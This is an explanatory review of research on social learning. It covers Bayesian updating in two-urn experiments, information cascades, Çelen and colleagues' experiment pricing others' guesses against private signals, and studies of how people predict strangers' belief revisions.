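# Do people assume that others update their beliefs by Bayes' rule? Beliefs about others' updating in social learning

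## What must you assume about other people to learn from their choices?

Economists call finding something out by watching other people social learning. For example, a diner picks the fuller of two restaurants, or an investor buys what other investors are buying. Each has some evidence of her own, called a private signal, and some social information, meaning other people's choices or stated opinions. How much she can learn from the social information depends on how those people got from their evidence to their choices, which she cannot see.

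The standard theory assumes that everyone revises beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula that probability theory prescribes for changing a belief in light of evidence, and that everyone takes it for granted that everyone else does too. Psychologists have tested since the 1960s whether people follow the rule themselves, but researchers still know little about whether people expect others to follow it, according to *How People Think Others Update Beliefs* (Agranov and Detkova, 2026).

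### One ball from one of two urns

Many of the experiments use a version of the same task. In *Belief Error and Non-Bayesian Social Learning*, Çelen, Geng and Li (2020) had a computer pick one of two urns with equal chance. Urn 1 held fifteen black balls and five white ones, and urn 2 held the reverse. For each participant, the computer drew one ball, put it back, and showed its colour to that participant alone. The participant then guessed which urn the computer had picked. The accuracy of this signal, p, is the chance that a drawn ball has the majority colour of its urn. These urns give p = 0.75, and other rounds used urns with p = 0.6 and p = 0.9.

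Bayes' rule is easiest to use in odds:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds of urn 1 against urn 2 before the participant sees a ball, here 1:1. The likelihood ratio is the chance of drawing the observed colour from urn 1 divided by the chance of drawing it from urn 2. For a black ball it is 0.75/0.25, or 3. One black ball therefore moves the odds from 1:1 to 3:1, which gives urn 1 a posterior (the probability after the evidence) of 0.75. A second black ball multiplies the odds by 3 again, to 9:1, and raises the posterior to 0.90. A white ball divides the odds by 3, so one ball of each colour leaves them at 1:1.

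Only the difference between the numbers of black and white balls matters. Drawing two black balls out of two is exactly as strong evidence as drawing 51 out of 100, although most people find the first far stronger. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each black ball adds about 1.1 to the log-odds and each white ball subtracts the same amount. This makes the log-odds scale convenient for measuring how many balls' worth of evidence a person extracts from somebody else's guess.

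### What another person's guess is worth

Suppose Ada draws a ball and guesses urn 1. Ben has drawn a black ball and hears Ada's guess, but does not see her ball. If Ada always guesses the urn her ball favours, Ben can infer that her ball was also black. He should update as if he had seen two black balls, which gives him a posterior of 0.90 for urn 1.

Now let Ada be less reliable. She follows her ball with probability f and goes against it otherwise. Her guess can be right in two ways: the ball points to the right urn and she follows it, or the ball misleads and she happens to go against it. The accuracy of her guess is therefore

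q = pf + (1 − p)(1 − f)

With p = 0.75 and f = 0.9, this comes to 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70. Her guess now has a likelihood ratio of 7:3 instead of 3:1. When Ben's own ball is black and her guess agrees with it, his odds are 7:1 instead of 9:1, so his posterior falls from 0.90 to 0.875.

That is a small loss, but doubt matters more when Ada and Ben disagree. If Ben's ball is black and a fully reliable Ada guesses urn 2, the evidence cancels and both urns are equally likely. With f = 0.9, the odds are 9:7 in favour of the urn his own ball suggests, a posterior of about 0.56, so he should follow his ball. Any doubt about Ada is enough to break the tie this way, so an observer who sees only Ben's guess can't tell how much he doubts her.

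The formula can also be written as q − ½ = (2f − 1)(p − ½), which shows that a guess keeps a fraction 2f − 1 of the signal's edge over a coin toss. That fraction is 80 percent at f = 0.9 and zero at f = 0.5. Below 0.5 it is negative, and Ben would do well to bet against her guess.

In the sessions where Çelen and colleagues gave no feedback, participants followed their ball between 87 and 97 percent of the time, and more often when the ball was more informative. The right-hand half of the table shows the formula's results with these rates as f.

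| Signal accuracy (p) | Guesses that followed the ball (f) | Accuracy of a guess (q) | Posterior after two agreeing balls | Posterior after own ball and an agreeing guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 87% | 0.574 | 0.692 | 0.669 |
| 0.75 | 96% | 0.730 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| 0.90 | 97% | 0.876 | 0.988 | 0.985 |

So someone who knew how these participants behave would discount their guesses only slightly. At p = 0.75, a well-calibrated person would expect a stranger's guess to be right 73 percent of the time, so an estimate of 60 percent shows too much distrust.

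People do seem to underestimate how accurate others are, at least when the task is to pay attention. In *Attention and Social Learning*, Dasaratha and He (2026) had 600 people judge whether orange or purple balls were in the majority in a grid of 225, and asked 393 others to estimate how accurate those judgements were. The estimates averaged 57 percent for people on a low piece rate and 60 percent for people on a high one, while the true figures were 63 and 69 percent. A person who acted on those average estimates would give each guess roughly half the weight it deserved, measured in log odds. But counting balls takes care and patience more than it takes Bayes' rule, so the result bears on whether people trust others' diligence and doesn't show what they think of others' reasoning.

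A guess in this task can reveal everything a person knows, because each person sees only one ball. If Ada had seen three balls, her guess would tell Ben only which colour was in the majority. He would put the chance that her guess was right at about 84 percent, or odds of 5.4:1, whether the balls she saw supported odds of 27:1 or only 3:1. Most choices outside the laboratory are coarse in this way, so an observer loses information even if the person she watches is a perfect Bayesian.

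### How a cascade starts

Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan stand in a line and guess in that order. Each has one ball and hears all the earlier guesses. All four are Bayesians, and each knows that the others are too. When the odds are even, they follow their own ball, which is the tie-breaking rule that Banerjee (1992) adopts in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*.

Ada guesses urn 1, so her ball was black. Ben also guesses urn 1. With a white ball he would have faced even odds and guessed urn 2, so Cleo can tell that his ball was black too. The two guesses give her odds of 9:1 for urn 1. Her own ball is white, which has a likelihood ratio of 1:3, so her odds fall to 3:1 and she guesses urn 1 despite her own evidence. With a black ball her odds would have been 27:1, and she would have made the same guess. Dan can work this out, so he learns nothing from her guess. Like Cleo, he and everyone after him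 can learn only from the first two guesses and their own ball.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) named this pattern an information cascade in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In a cascade, people rationally ignore their own signals and follow the choices of those before them. One of their examples is the submission of their own paper. A referee who hears that two journals have rejected it leans towards rejecting it too, and a third rejection then makes its record look worse but adds little information about the paper's quality.

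Their version differs only in that a person at even odds tosses a coin. Ben might therefore have guessed urn 1 with a white ball, so the two guesses give Cleo odds of only 4.2:1. Her white ball lowers the odds to 1.4:1, which still favors urn 1, so the cascade still starts. At p = 0.75, about one cascade in five (19 percent) settles on the wrong urn if people toss a coin at even odds, compared with one in ten if they follow their own ball. A person guessing alone is wrong one time in four, so watching others helps. But the cascade prevents a larger gain, since a long enough line would almost never be wrong if everyone could see every ball.

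It also makes the crowd's behaviour easy to change. Even after a thousand identical guesses, the public evidence is still equivalent to only two balls. If everyone is then shown a single white ball, the odds drop to 3:1. The next person to draw white is at even odds and guesses according to her own ball, so guesses carry information again. Bikhchandani and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why fashions and mass behaviour can change so quickly.

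In Banerjee's example, a hundred people choose between restaurants A and B, and the prior odds favour A by 51 to 49. Ninety-nine of them have a private signal that B is better, but the one person whose signal favours A arrives first and goes there. The second arrival sees that choice, reckons that it cancels her own signal, and follows the prior to A, as does everyone after her. If she had acted on her own signal, the third arrival would have learned from it, and the crowd would have ended up at B, the better restaurant. Banerjee calls the harm her choice does to those behind her a herd externality.

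She follows the first diner against her own signal only if she is nearly certain that he followed his. If signals have accuracy 0.75 and she thinks he would go against his even one time in fifty, his choice is slightly weaker evidence than her signal. The 51–49 prior is too weak to make up the difference, so she goes to the other restaurant, and the crowd does not simply follow the first diner.

Ada's line is harder to disrupt, because Cleo weighs two guesses against one ball. If she believes that Ada and Ben each follow their balls with probability f = 0.9, their guesses are worth 7:3 each, or about 5.4:1 together, and she still joins them. She follows her own ball only if she puts f below about 0.77. At f = 0.7 the two guesses together are worth 2.25:1, so she goes with her white ball, and it takes three matching guesses in a row to start a cascade. Even then, Dan has to know that Cleo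 shared his doubts, since otherwise he would assume that she had copied Ada and Ben and would learn nothing from her guess.

Cascades of this kind occur only when choices are coarse and signals are limited in strength. *Lecture 14* (Pei 2021), a set of teaching slides, lists two classic results on when Bayesians end up choosing correctly. They do so when some private signals are arbitrarily strong, or when the range of possible actions is rich enough, as when each person states a probability instead of naming an urn. Both results assume that people interpret one another's choices correctly.

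### Four assumptions, one on top of another

Banerjee puts the whole requirement in a single line: "the structure of the game and Bayesian rationality are common knowledge". Common knowledge means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. For the purpose of testing it, the assumption comes apart into a ladder of four rungs:

- **(A)** People apply Bayes' rule to their private signals.
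- **(B)** People believe that others apply Bayes' rule to their private signals.
- **(C)** People apply Bayes' rule to social information.
- **(D)** People believe that others apply Bayes' rule to social information.

Ada needs only A, since she has nobody to watch. Ben needs B to infer her ball from her guess, and C to combine that ball with his own. D matters for people later in the line, such as Dan, who has to understand that Cleo was already following the others. If he doesn't, he counts her guess as a third black ball and puts the odds at 27:1 instead of 9:1.

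B and C are easy to confuse. If Ben thinks Ada misjudges her evidence one time in ten, and therefore settles on 7:1, he has given up B but still satisfies C, because he applies Bayes' rule correctly to his own view of how Ada behaves. If that view is wrong, economists say he has a misspecified model, and his conclusion may be very wrong even though his arithmetic is correct.

The ladder continues above D with beliefs about beliefs about others. These higher-order beliefs are one reason why laboratory data on imitation are hard to interpret. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups choose over several rounds. It describes the treatment in which participants see actions as "difficult to analyze within a rational framework" because higher-order beliefs matter so much.

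The ladder also depends on two side assumptions, which Çelen and colleagues state explicitly. The first is shared payoffs. Ben must believe that a correct guess is worth the same to Ada as to him, and that she has no hidden reason to prefer one urn. This is close to safe in the laboratory, where the experimenter sets the rewards and announces them, but doubtful with restaurants, because the first diner may just like spicy food. The second is optimal choice given belief, meaning that Ada names whichever urn she thinks more likely. If she gets the odds right but presses the wrong key, her guess misleads Ben just as much as if she had got the odds wrong. Ben's f might therefore be low because he doubts Ada's reasoning, her motives, or her ability to press the right key, and it can be evidence about B only in a design that rules out the last two.

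Çelen and colleagues also observe that most models called "non-Bayesian" are less radical than they sound, because they drop an assumption about social information but keep A and B as common knowledge. Naive inference drops D. In Pei's definition, each person believes that all her predecessors followed their own signals. DeGroot learning drops C, since people replace their opinion with a fixed weighted average of their own and their neighbours' opinions instead of applying Bayes' rule. The belief-error model of Çelen and colleagues drops A and B, the two most basic assumptions. In this model, each person's posterior varies randomly around the Bayesian one, and people expect the same of others.

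The literature has no settled name for what B is about. Agranov and Detkova, who study how one person expects another to revise an opinion, speak of "second-order beliefs", because they count a belief about the world (such as which urn it is) as first-order and a belief about somebody else's belief as second-order. Çelen and colleagues start counting at beliefs about other people, so they call Ben's view of how Ada handles evidence a "first-order belief", and his view of what Ada thinks about others would be second-order. The phrase "belief about others' updating" avoids the ambiguity.

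### People do not follow Bayes' rule themselves

Rung A is the one that researchers have tested most, and it fails. The usual way of measuring the failure goes back to Grether (1980), in *Bayes rule as a descriptive model*, an experiment on whether people ignore prior information, as psychologists had reported. Grether found that inexperienced or unpaid participants did; for the others the evidence was less clear. His rule adds two exponents to Bayes' rule:

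posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^c × (prior odds)^d

Bayes' rule is the case c = d = 1. If c is below 1, the person changes her beliefs less than the evidence warrants, which is called under-inference. If d is below 1, she gives too little weight to what she believed before, which psychologists call base-rate neglect.

Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, pooled the urn experiments, most of them from psychology journals of the 1960s and early 1970s. He illustrates the size of the error with a hypothetical case from the psychologist Ward Edwards. One urn has 70 percent red chips and the other has 70 percent blue, and a dozen draws from one of them give eight red and four blue. Most people put the chance that the chips came from the mostly red urn at 70 or 80 percent, but the correct answer is 97 percent.

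For a single signal, c averages 0.70 across sixteen such problems and 0.86 across the seven in which the experimenters paid for accuracy. In the two-urn task with p = 0.75, people with those values of c would report 0.68 and 0.72 when the correct answer is 0.75. Updating is much further from Bayes' rule with larger samples. Over all the experiments that showed a whole sample at once, c averages 0.20 and d averages 0.60, compared with 0.38 and 0.43 in those that paid for accuracy. Where signals arrived one at a time and people reported a belief after each, the averages are c = 0.53 and d = 0.88.

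Benjamin concluded that under-inference is "by far the dominant direction of bias". Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, showed that this holds only when signals are strong enough. None of the symmetric experiments in Benjamin's collection had used a signal of accuracy below 0.6. Augenblick and colleagues gave 500 people signals of sixteen different strengths. People moved their beliefs too far after weak signals, by a factor of about two for the weakest, and too little after signals with an accuracy above about 0.64. On the fitted curve, the average belief after a ball with p = 0.75 is 0.72, the same as Benjamin's figure for paid participants. It is 0.83 for p = 0.9 and 0.61 for p = 0.6, which is nearly correct.

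When people see a single ball and the prior odds are even, under-inference alone does not make their guesses poor evidence. Someone who should say 75 percent but says 68 still guesses the urn that her ball favours, and would do so with any c above zero, so f stays at 1. f falls when random error sometimes puts people's beliefs on the wrong side of one half, which is why Çelen and colleagues built their model around such error. They point out that a rival model, in which people always stop partway between the prior and the Bayesian posterior, predicts that nobody ever guesses against the ball, whereas some of their participants did.

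If Ada states a probability instead of naming an urn, and Ben does not know how strong her evidence was, her under-inference matters a good deal, and it has the opposite effect. Suppose her c is 0.70 and she reports 68 percent after a signal that justifies 75 percent. If Ben assumes she is Bayesian, he reads her report as odds of 2.2:1, adds the evidence of his own black ball, and reaches 87 percent, when the combined evidence supports 90 percent. If he knew how cautious she was, he would treat her report as stronger evidence than it appears.

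Ben under-infers as well. Based on the averages for signals that arrive one at a time, a participant who sees one black ball and then another ends up with a belief of about 0.75, which a Bayesian would reach after the first ball. If Ben updates too little on Ada's guess, he may have a low opinion of her reasoning, or he may be treating her guess as he would treat another ball of his own. A test of B therefore has to compare his response to her guess with his response to a ball. A researcher who compared his response to her guess with Bayes' rule instead would mistake his own caution for distrust of her.

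## Do people believe that others apply Bayes' rule to a private signal?

In some rounds of their urn experiment, Çelen and colleagues asked each participant how much she would pay to see more balls, and in others how much she would pay to see other people's guesses. A participant who thinks that others always follow their ball should name the same price for both. In the sessions without feedback, participants offered about a fifth less for the guesses.

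### How the experiment worked

One hundred undergraduates at Xiamen University took part in 2014, in five sessions of twenty. In each round, a participant saw one ball, with an accuracy of 0.6, 0.75 or 0.9, and made a first guess. They then received 300 tokens and stated the most they would pay for further evidence, which was either one or three more balls from the same urn or the first guesses of one or three other participants. Each participant played five rounds in each of the twelve resulting conditions, for a total of sixty.

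The computer then drew an asking price at random between 0 and 300 tokens. If her stated price was at least as high, she paid the asking price, saw the evidence and guessed again. Otherwise she kept her tokens and her first guess stood. This is the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method. Her stated price determines whether she buys but not what she pays, so she does best to state the most she would be willing to pay. She may buy at a loss if she states more, or miss a bargain if she states less. At the end the computer picked one round for payment, and a correct final guess in that round earned another 300 tokens, or 30 yuan. Average earnings were about 50 yuan (8 US dollars). In two of the five sessions, participants also learned after every round which urn the computer had used.

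The guesses on sale all came from people who had seen one ball and nothing else, so a buyer doesn't have to work out who copied whom or how others interpret social information (rung D). If Ben trusts Ada to follow her ball, buying her guess gives him the same information as seeing her ball.

Çelen and colleagues prove that the two prices are equal for Bayesians who maximise expected utility, whatever their attitude to risk. The prices should also be equal if Ben under-infers or has only a vague idea of what information is worth, because these faults move both prices together as long as he treats a ball he has inferred like a ball he has seen.

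### What the evidence was worth and what people offered

One further ball is worth nothing to a Bayesian. After a black ball, a second black one confirms her guess and a white one brings the odds back to even, so she never has a reason to switch. Three further balls help only if all three are white. The rise in her chance of being right is

(1 − p)p³ − p(1 − p)³ = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

At p = 0.75, she sees three white balls about 12 percent of the time, and switching then raises her chance of being right from 10 to 90 percent. Averaged over all cases, the gain is 9.4 percentage points, which is worth 28.1 tokens when the prize is 300. The value is lower at p = 0.6, because the extra balls are weak evidence, and at p = 0.9, because the first ball is usually enough.

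The table gives the average prices in tokens, for balls and then for guesses.

| | p = 0.6 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three observations, Bayesian value | 14.4 | 28.1 | 21.6 |
| Three observations, no feedback | 94 / 74 | 97 / 76 | 98 / 79 |
| Three observations, feedback | 83 / 62 | 66 / 53 | 35 / 32 |
| One observation, Bayesian value | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One observation, no feedback | 49 / 40 | 51 / 42 | 66 / 51 |
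| One observation, feedback | 54 / 44 | 37 / 34 | 28 / 23 |

On average, people priced guesses lower than balls in every condition. Without feedback, all six differences are significant at the 5 percent level in one-sided tests. With feedback, five of the six are, but the evidence is weaker. When Çelen and colleagues compared the whole distributions of prices instead of the averages, they found a significant difference only when they pooled all the feedback conditions, not in any single one. Some of the reported p-values are also hard to reconcile with the reported standard errors. For one observation at p = 0.75, the average prices of 37 and 34 have standard errors of 4.0 and 4.2. If the two averages were independent, their difference would be about half its standard error, yet the reported p-value is 0.039. Perhaps the test took into account that the same people stated both prices. Only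 forty people took part with feedback, so the weaker result may partly reflect the small sample.

Participants also differed a good deal, which the averages don't show. Some offered more for guesses than for balls, and others offered about the same for both.

Buyers' second guesses support the same conclusion as the prices. Participants bought evidence in 1,230 of the 6,000 rounds. Their second guess went against their own first ball 22 percent of the time after they saw more balls and 16 percent after they saw other people's guesses, a difference significant only at the 10 percent level. This difference appears where the new evidence exactly balances the old and any doubt breaks the tie, so the second guesses suggest that some distrust exists but can't show how much.

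### How much distrust would have been justified?

Participants did not always follow their ball, so a buyer who knew this would pay somewhat less for a guess. By the discount formula, the accuracy of a guess without feedback, q, was only slightly lower than that of a ball (for example, 0.574 instead of 0.6).

But even a small loss of accuracy can lower the price substantially. A Bayesian who buys three guesses still switches only if all three contradict her, and her gain is now (1 − p)q³ − p(1 − q)³. At p = 0.6 that comes to 8.8 tokens instead of 14.4, which justifies a discount of 39 percent. The next table repeats the calculation for the other conditions. Its feedback rows use the shares of guesses that followed the ball in the feedback sessions (90, 97 and 99.5 percent).

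| Discount on three guesses | p = 0.6 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, actual | 21% | 22% | 19% |
| No feedback, justified | 39% | 12% | 9% |
| Feedback, actual | 25% | 20% | 9% |
| Feedback, justified | 30% | 9% | 2% |

If prices are proportional to the gain in accuracy, participants distrusted each other too much at accuracies of 0.75 and 0.9, and too little at 0.6. Without feedback, the discount hardly changes with accuracy, although other people's reliability does, so it looks more like a fixed discount on any second-hand information than an estimate of how often others are wrong. With feedback, the discount shrinks as accuracy rises. Participants in those sessions may have learned something about how reliable a guess is, or only how to name more sensible prices.

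### The belief-error model

Çelen and colleagues take a different route to the same question, with a model in which people's beliefs contain random error. Suppose the Bayesian posterior after some evidence is P. In the model, a person's actual belief is a random draw from a beta distribution, a family of curves confined to the range from 0 to 1:

belief ~ Beta(P/γ, (1 − P)/γ)

The draws average P, and their variance is P(1 − P) × γ/(1 + γ). So γ (gamma) measures how noisy the person's own beliefs are, and she is Bayesian when γ = 0. At P = 0.75 and γ = 0.16, her belief has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. The further P is from one half, the less often the draw falls on the wrong side of one half, which fits the finding that people follow a ball more often when it is more accurate.

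She assumes that other people's beliefs scatter in the same way, but with an error of θ (theta), which may differ from γ. At θ = 0, she thinks others always follow their ball, so a guess is worth as much to her as a ball. As θ rises, she thinks others go against their ball more often, so the discount formula lowers the value of their guesses.

The model also gives a strange explanation for why anyone pays for a single extra ball. People in the model foresee that their beliefs will be noisy, yet treat the noise as information. They know that they will draw a new belief when new evidence arrives. Suppose a white ball follows a black one, so that the evidence is balanced. The person's new belief will almost certainly be some way from one half, so she will act on it and think she is more likely to be right than wrong. She counts this in advance as a benefit of buying the ball. At the average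 estimated γ, she expects to be right about 65 percent of the time on balanced evidence, when the true figure is 50 percent.

That still doesn't produce prices as high as the observed ones. No evidence can raise the chance of being right by more than one half, which limits the price to 150 tokens, and participants named prices all the way up to 300. Çelen and colleagues therefore add a taste for confidence, α (alpha), which is the satisfaction of probably being right. They borrow the idea from an experiment by Eliaz and Schotter, who found that people pay to learn how likely it is that a decision was correct. The price becomes

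price = (prize + α) × expected rise in the chance of being right

with a floor of zero and a ceiling of 300. The estimated α averages 2.17 times the cash prize, so a correct guess about an urn would have to be worth more than three times what the experiment paid for it. That is hard to take literally. More likely α soaks up whatever made people overbid. It applies to balls and guesses alike, so it doesn't create the gap between them.

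### Do people exaggerate others' errors?

The estimates use all 6,000 rounds and let γ, θ and α differ from person to person. On average, θ is 0.217 and γ is 0.162. The model fits far worse if θ is set to zero, so that everyone thinks others are Bayesian (p = 0.00000016), and slightly worse if the average θ is required to be no larger than the average γ (p = 0.047). Çelen and colleagues conclude that people allow for others' errors and also exaggerate them.

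The conclusion that people allow for errors is well supported, at least within the model. The evidence for exaggeration is marginal, because the difference between θ and γ is about one and a half times the standard error of θ, and a two-sided test would give p = 0.093.

The implied difference in behaviour is also tiny. With p = 0.6, the estimated γ implies that people follow their ball about 76 percent of the time, and the estimated θ implies that they expect others to do so about 74 percent of the time. With p = 0.75, the figures are about 93 and 92 percent.

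A larger problem is that participants followed the 0.6 ball 88 percent of the time, averaged over all sessions. Their guesses were much less noisy than the model implies, probably because γ also has to account for how much their prices varied from round to round. A supposed rate of 74 percent therefore seriously exaggerates how often others err. But the simple calculation above found that people discounted guesses too little at this same accuracy. The two results disagree because buyers in the model pay partly for a fresh draw of belief, which a poor guess provides as well as a good one. Their prices therefore respond weakly to the quality of a guess, and it takes a lot of supposed error to produce a discount of 20 percent. The prices alone can't show whether people exaggerate others' errors, because the answer depends on how one translates prices into beliefs.

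The assumption that beliefs are right on average is doubtful too. In experiments on what they call cognitive uncertainty, Enke and Graeber found that people compress probabilities towards 50:50, especially those who are less sure of their answers. A model with both compression and noise might give quite different values of γ and θ.

### Can the prices bear the weight?

The prices are so high that they may not measure the value of information at all. At p = 0.9, a participant who has seen one ball is already right nine times in ten, so even being told the answer would be worth only 30 tokens. Yet without feedback, participants offered 98 tokens for three more balls and 66 for one.

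Mistakes of this kind cost little. Someone who values three balls at 28 tokens but says 97 loses about 8 tokens (0.8 yuan) on average, and only if that round is the one in sixty that counts. Çelen and colleagues acknowledge that people may misunderstand the pricing method and overbid, but argue that this should affect balls and guesses alike. This is a fair defence of the gap's direction but not of its size, because if people multiply every price by four, the gap also becomes four times as large.

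Another reason for doubt is that every participant completed the six conditions with balls before the six with guesses in each cycle of twelve rounds. If people offered less as the session went on, guesses would look less valuable for a reason unrelated to other people.

A steady decline in prices cannot fully explain the gap, though. The guess conditions came only six rounds after the matching ball conditions, so prices would have had to fall by more than 3 tokens a round to produce a gap of 20. Over the session that would be a fall of about 200 tokens, more than people offered at the start. Results are similar in the last 24 rounds, so the gap does not come from early confusion. A contrast effect could still recur in every cycle. A participant who has just priced three balls may feel that she ought to give a different answer when asked about three guesses. Showing half the participants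 the guesses first would have addressed this.

### Doubting others' beliefs or doubting their choices

Even if the gap is real and reflects doubt about other people, the doubt may not concern Bayes' rule. Ben may just expect Ada to click on the wrong urn. Çelen and colleagues dismiss this possibility because choosing what one thinks best is basic rationality and the task is simple. But judging a single ball is just as simple. A suspicious participant also had some reason to expect careless clicking, because a first guess didn't count if the person who made it went on to buy more evidence, which happened in about one round in five.

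The prices that participants offered for a chance to change their guess are evidence against a model in which people hold correct beliefs but make random errors when they choose. In such a model, someone who has guessed against her ball realises that she has probably picked the wrong urn, so she should offer more. Participants who had guessed against their ball did not offer significantly different prices from the rest (p = 0.19), but there were only about 360 such guesses, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

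In another version of the choice-error model, random shocks to the payoffs make people choose the wrong urn. Çelen and colleagues object that this is circular when the data include prices, because a price is already a statement about payoffs. They estimated it anyway, and it fitted much worse than their own model, with a log-likelihood of −2,880 against −2,163.

Both arguments concern participants' own errors, not their beliefs about other people's. A person whose own mistakes come from muddled beliefs may still attribute other people's mistakes to carelessness. In the choice-error model, too, the estimated error that people attribute to others is larger than their own. So the conclusion that people believe others are noisier holds for either kind of error, but the conclusion that they doubt others' use of Bayes' rule depends on which kind one assumes.

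Independent evidence supports the idea that people's own beliefs fluctuate. Wolff and Folli (2024), in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, used a game in which a participant chooses one of four boxes and wins 7 euros if a randomly chosen person from an earlier experiment picked a different one. Participants also stated how likely that person was to have chosen each box. In one treatment they answered this question again after seven seconds, with no new information, and often gave different probabilities. Wolff and Folli explain this with a model of the same type, in which people draw a belief at random each time they need one. They also found that people act against their stated beliefs more often when they are less certain of them, even after allowing for how much a mistake would cost. However, predicting which box a stranger will choose leaves more room for wavering than interpreting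 a ball drawn from an urn of known composition, and Wolff and Folli did not ask whether people expect others to waver.

People may put a lower price on others' guesses without doubting how those others reason or click. Conlon et al. (2026), in *Not Learning from Others*, found that people give less weight to a partner's signals than to their own even when they watch the partner draw the balls. If people in Xiamen also underweighted others' signals, the model would have wrongly counted this as a belief about others' errors, since θ is the only parameter that allows for a difference between guesses and balls.

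### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

The paper by Çelen and colleagues has apparently not been published in a journal. They issued it as a working paper in 2018, 2019 and 2020, and the 2018 version already contains the same data and estimates. EconPapers' *Details about Sen Geng*, updated in June 2026, still lists it as a working paper. The bibliographic database IDEAS lists two works that cite it: the paper by Wolff and Folli, and *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2023), a theoretical paper that cites it only as an example of the use of beta distributions.

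The most similar experiments have people choose between the two kinds of evidence instead of pricing them. In *Information choice in a social learning experiment* (Duffy, Hopkins and colleagues, 2019), participants could see a private signal or the guesses of those before them, but not both, and they differed widely in how rational and how biased their choices were. According to Arieli and colleagues, a further experiment of this kind, *Lone wolf or herd animal?* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2021), found one sizeable group that gave private information too much weight and another that gave it too little. This matches the spread of prices in Xiamen and is a reason not to read an average discount as a belief that everybody shares.

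Stated beliefs suggest that the doubt may also depend on the situation. In *Non-Bayesian updating in a social learning experiment*, De Filippis, Guarino and colleagues (2020) asked people to predict the value of a good after seeing one predecessor's prediction, and again after seeing a signal of their own. People gave their own signal the weight that Bayes' rule prescribes when it agreed with what they already believed, but too much weight when it disagreed. The proposed explanation is that people are unsure how rational the predecessor is, and resolve that doubt differently depending on their own signal. A single number such as θ can't capture this distrust, because it fixes Ben's view of Ada before he looks at his own ball.

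## How do people predict another person's change of belief?

Prices are only indirect evidence of what one person thinks of another's reasoning. A simpler method is to tell participants what someone first believed and what evidence he then received, and ask them what he believes now. In the few experiments that do this, people mostly predict that others will revise their beliefs much as they themselves do, which differs from what the prices in Xiamen suggest.

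### What a Bayesian would predict

Anne thinks a statement has an 80 percent chance of being true, and Bob thinks the chance is 20 percent. Each knows the other's opinion but doesn't see it as a reason to change their own. Bob is about to get an answer of "true" or "false" from a source that is right 90 percent of the time, and Anne will not hear it. What probability should she expect Bob to give the statement afterwards, on average?

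Bob's prior odds are 1:4. A "true" report raises them to 9:4, a posterior of 0.69, and a "false" report lowers them to 1:36, a posterior of 0.03. Anne can work out both posteriors from Bob's prior, whatever her own opinion, but her opinion affects how likely she thinks each report is. She expects a "true" report with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so on average she should expect Bob to end up at 0.74 × 0.69 + 0.26 × 0.03 = 0.52. Bob gives a "true" report a probability of only 0.26, so his expected posterior is 0.20, equal to his prior. If the source is right only 65 percent of the time, a "true" report moves Bob to 0.32 and a "false" report moves him to 0.12. Anne then gives a "true" report a probability of 0.59 and should expect Bob to end up at only 0.24 on average.

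Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021), in *Information Validates the Prior*, proved that this pattern is general. If Anne and Bob share a prior, she should expect no shift in his belief on average, because the possible rises and falls, weighted by their probabilities, cancel out. Economists call this the martingale property. If their priors differ, she should expect information to move his belief towards her own prior on average, though not past it, and to move it further when the source is more informative. Bob should expect the same of Anne, since each thinks the evidence will mostly support their own view. With a perfect source, both know that they will end up agreeing, but each expects that, on average, only the other's belief will shift.

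The theorem holds on average, but a single report can move two people's beliefs further apart. If Anne starts at 1 percent and Bob at 10 percent, a "true" report from the 90 percent source moves them to 8 and 50 percent. For statements that are either true or false, the theorem needs no further conditions. With more than two possibilities, Kartik and colleagues require that higher signals point consistently to higher states and that one person's prior leans consistently higher than the other's.

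In the true-or-false case, with accuracy θ, the result reduces to one line:

expected posterior = Bob's prior + (Anne's prior − Bob's prior) × (2θ − 1) × spread

The spread is the distance between Bob's two possible posteriors. A more accurate source increases the pull towards Anne in two ways. It makes Anne and Bob disagree more about which report is coming (the factor 2θ − 1), and it makes Bob react more strongly to whichever report he gets (the spread). In the example, raising the accuracy from 0.65 to 0.90 increases the spread from 0.20 to 0.67 and the pull from under 4 percentage points to 32.

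### Predicting strangers' opinions

Agranov and Detkova tested these predictions in 2024 with 603 Americans recruited through the online platform Prolific. They used twelve factual statements, including that rhino horn is made of keratin, the protein in hair and nails, and that the United States spent more than a tenth of its 2023 federal budget on foreign aid. A participant first reported how likely she thought a statement was to be true, then received a signal about it with a known accuracy of 65 or 90 percent, and reported her new belief.

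The first of three groups did this for all twelve statements. The other two groups did it for six statements and predicted the first group's answers for the other six. In one of these groups, each participant saw a stranger's prior, signal and signal accuracy, and predicted the stranger's posterior. In the other, each participant saw the accuracy but no signals, and predicted the average posterior of several strangers with the same prior. The strangers' priors were 10, 20, 60, 70, 90 or 100 percent. One in five participants could win a $10 bonus, depending on a randomly chosen answer.

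An experimenter could create different priors by showing Anne and Bob different balls from an urn, but if Anne then learned that Bob had reached an odd conclusion from the ones he saw, she would know something about his reasoning before the test began. Real opinions avoid this problem but give the experimenter less control. Each statement came with a single fixed prior for the strangers, so one can't cleanly separate the effect of the prior from that of the statement.

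When Anne and Bob started within 5 points of each other, which happened in 164 of the 1,212 predictions of an average, participants expected almost no shift. The average predicted change did not differ significantly from zero with the less accurate source, and was small but significant with the more accurate one (about 5 points, p = 0.03).

This is weaker support for Bayesian thinking than it may seem. If people expect everyone to drift towards 50 percent, their predictions would be too high for strangers who start low and too low for strangers who start high, and these errors could cancel in the average. There is some sign of this. An ordinary regression line implies that people expect someone at 10 percent to end up around 24, and someone at 90 percent to end up around 86. Agranov and Detkova prefer a line through the medians, which stays within about 6 points of the starting belief. Their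 reason is that answers can't go below 0 or above 100, so careless errors near the ends fall inwards. That is reasonable, but the median participant may also have just repeated the prior on her screen.

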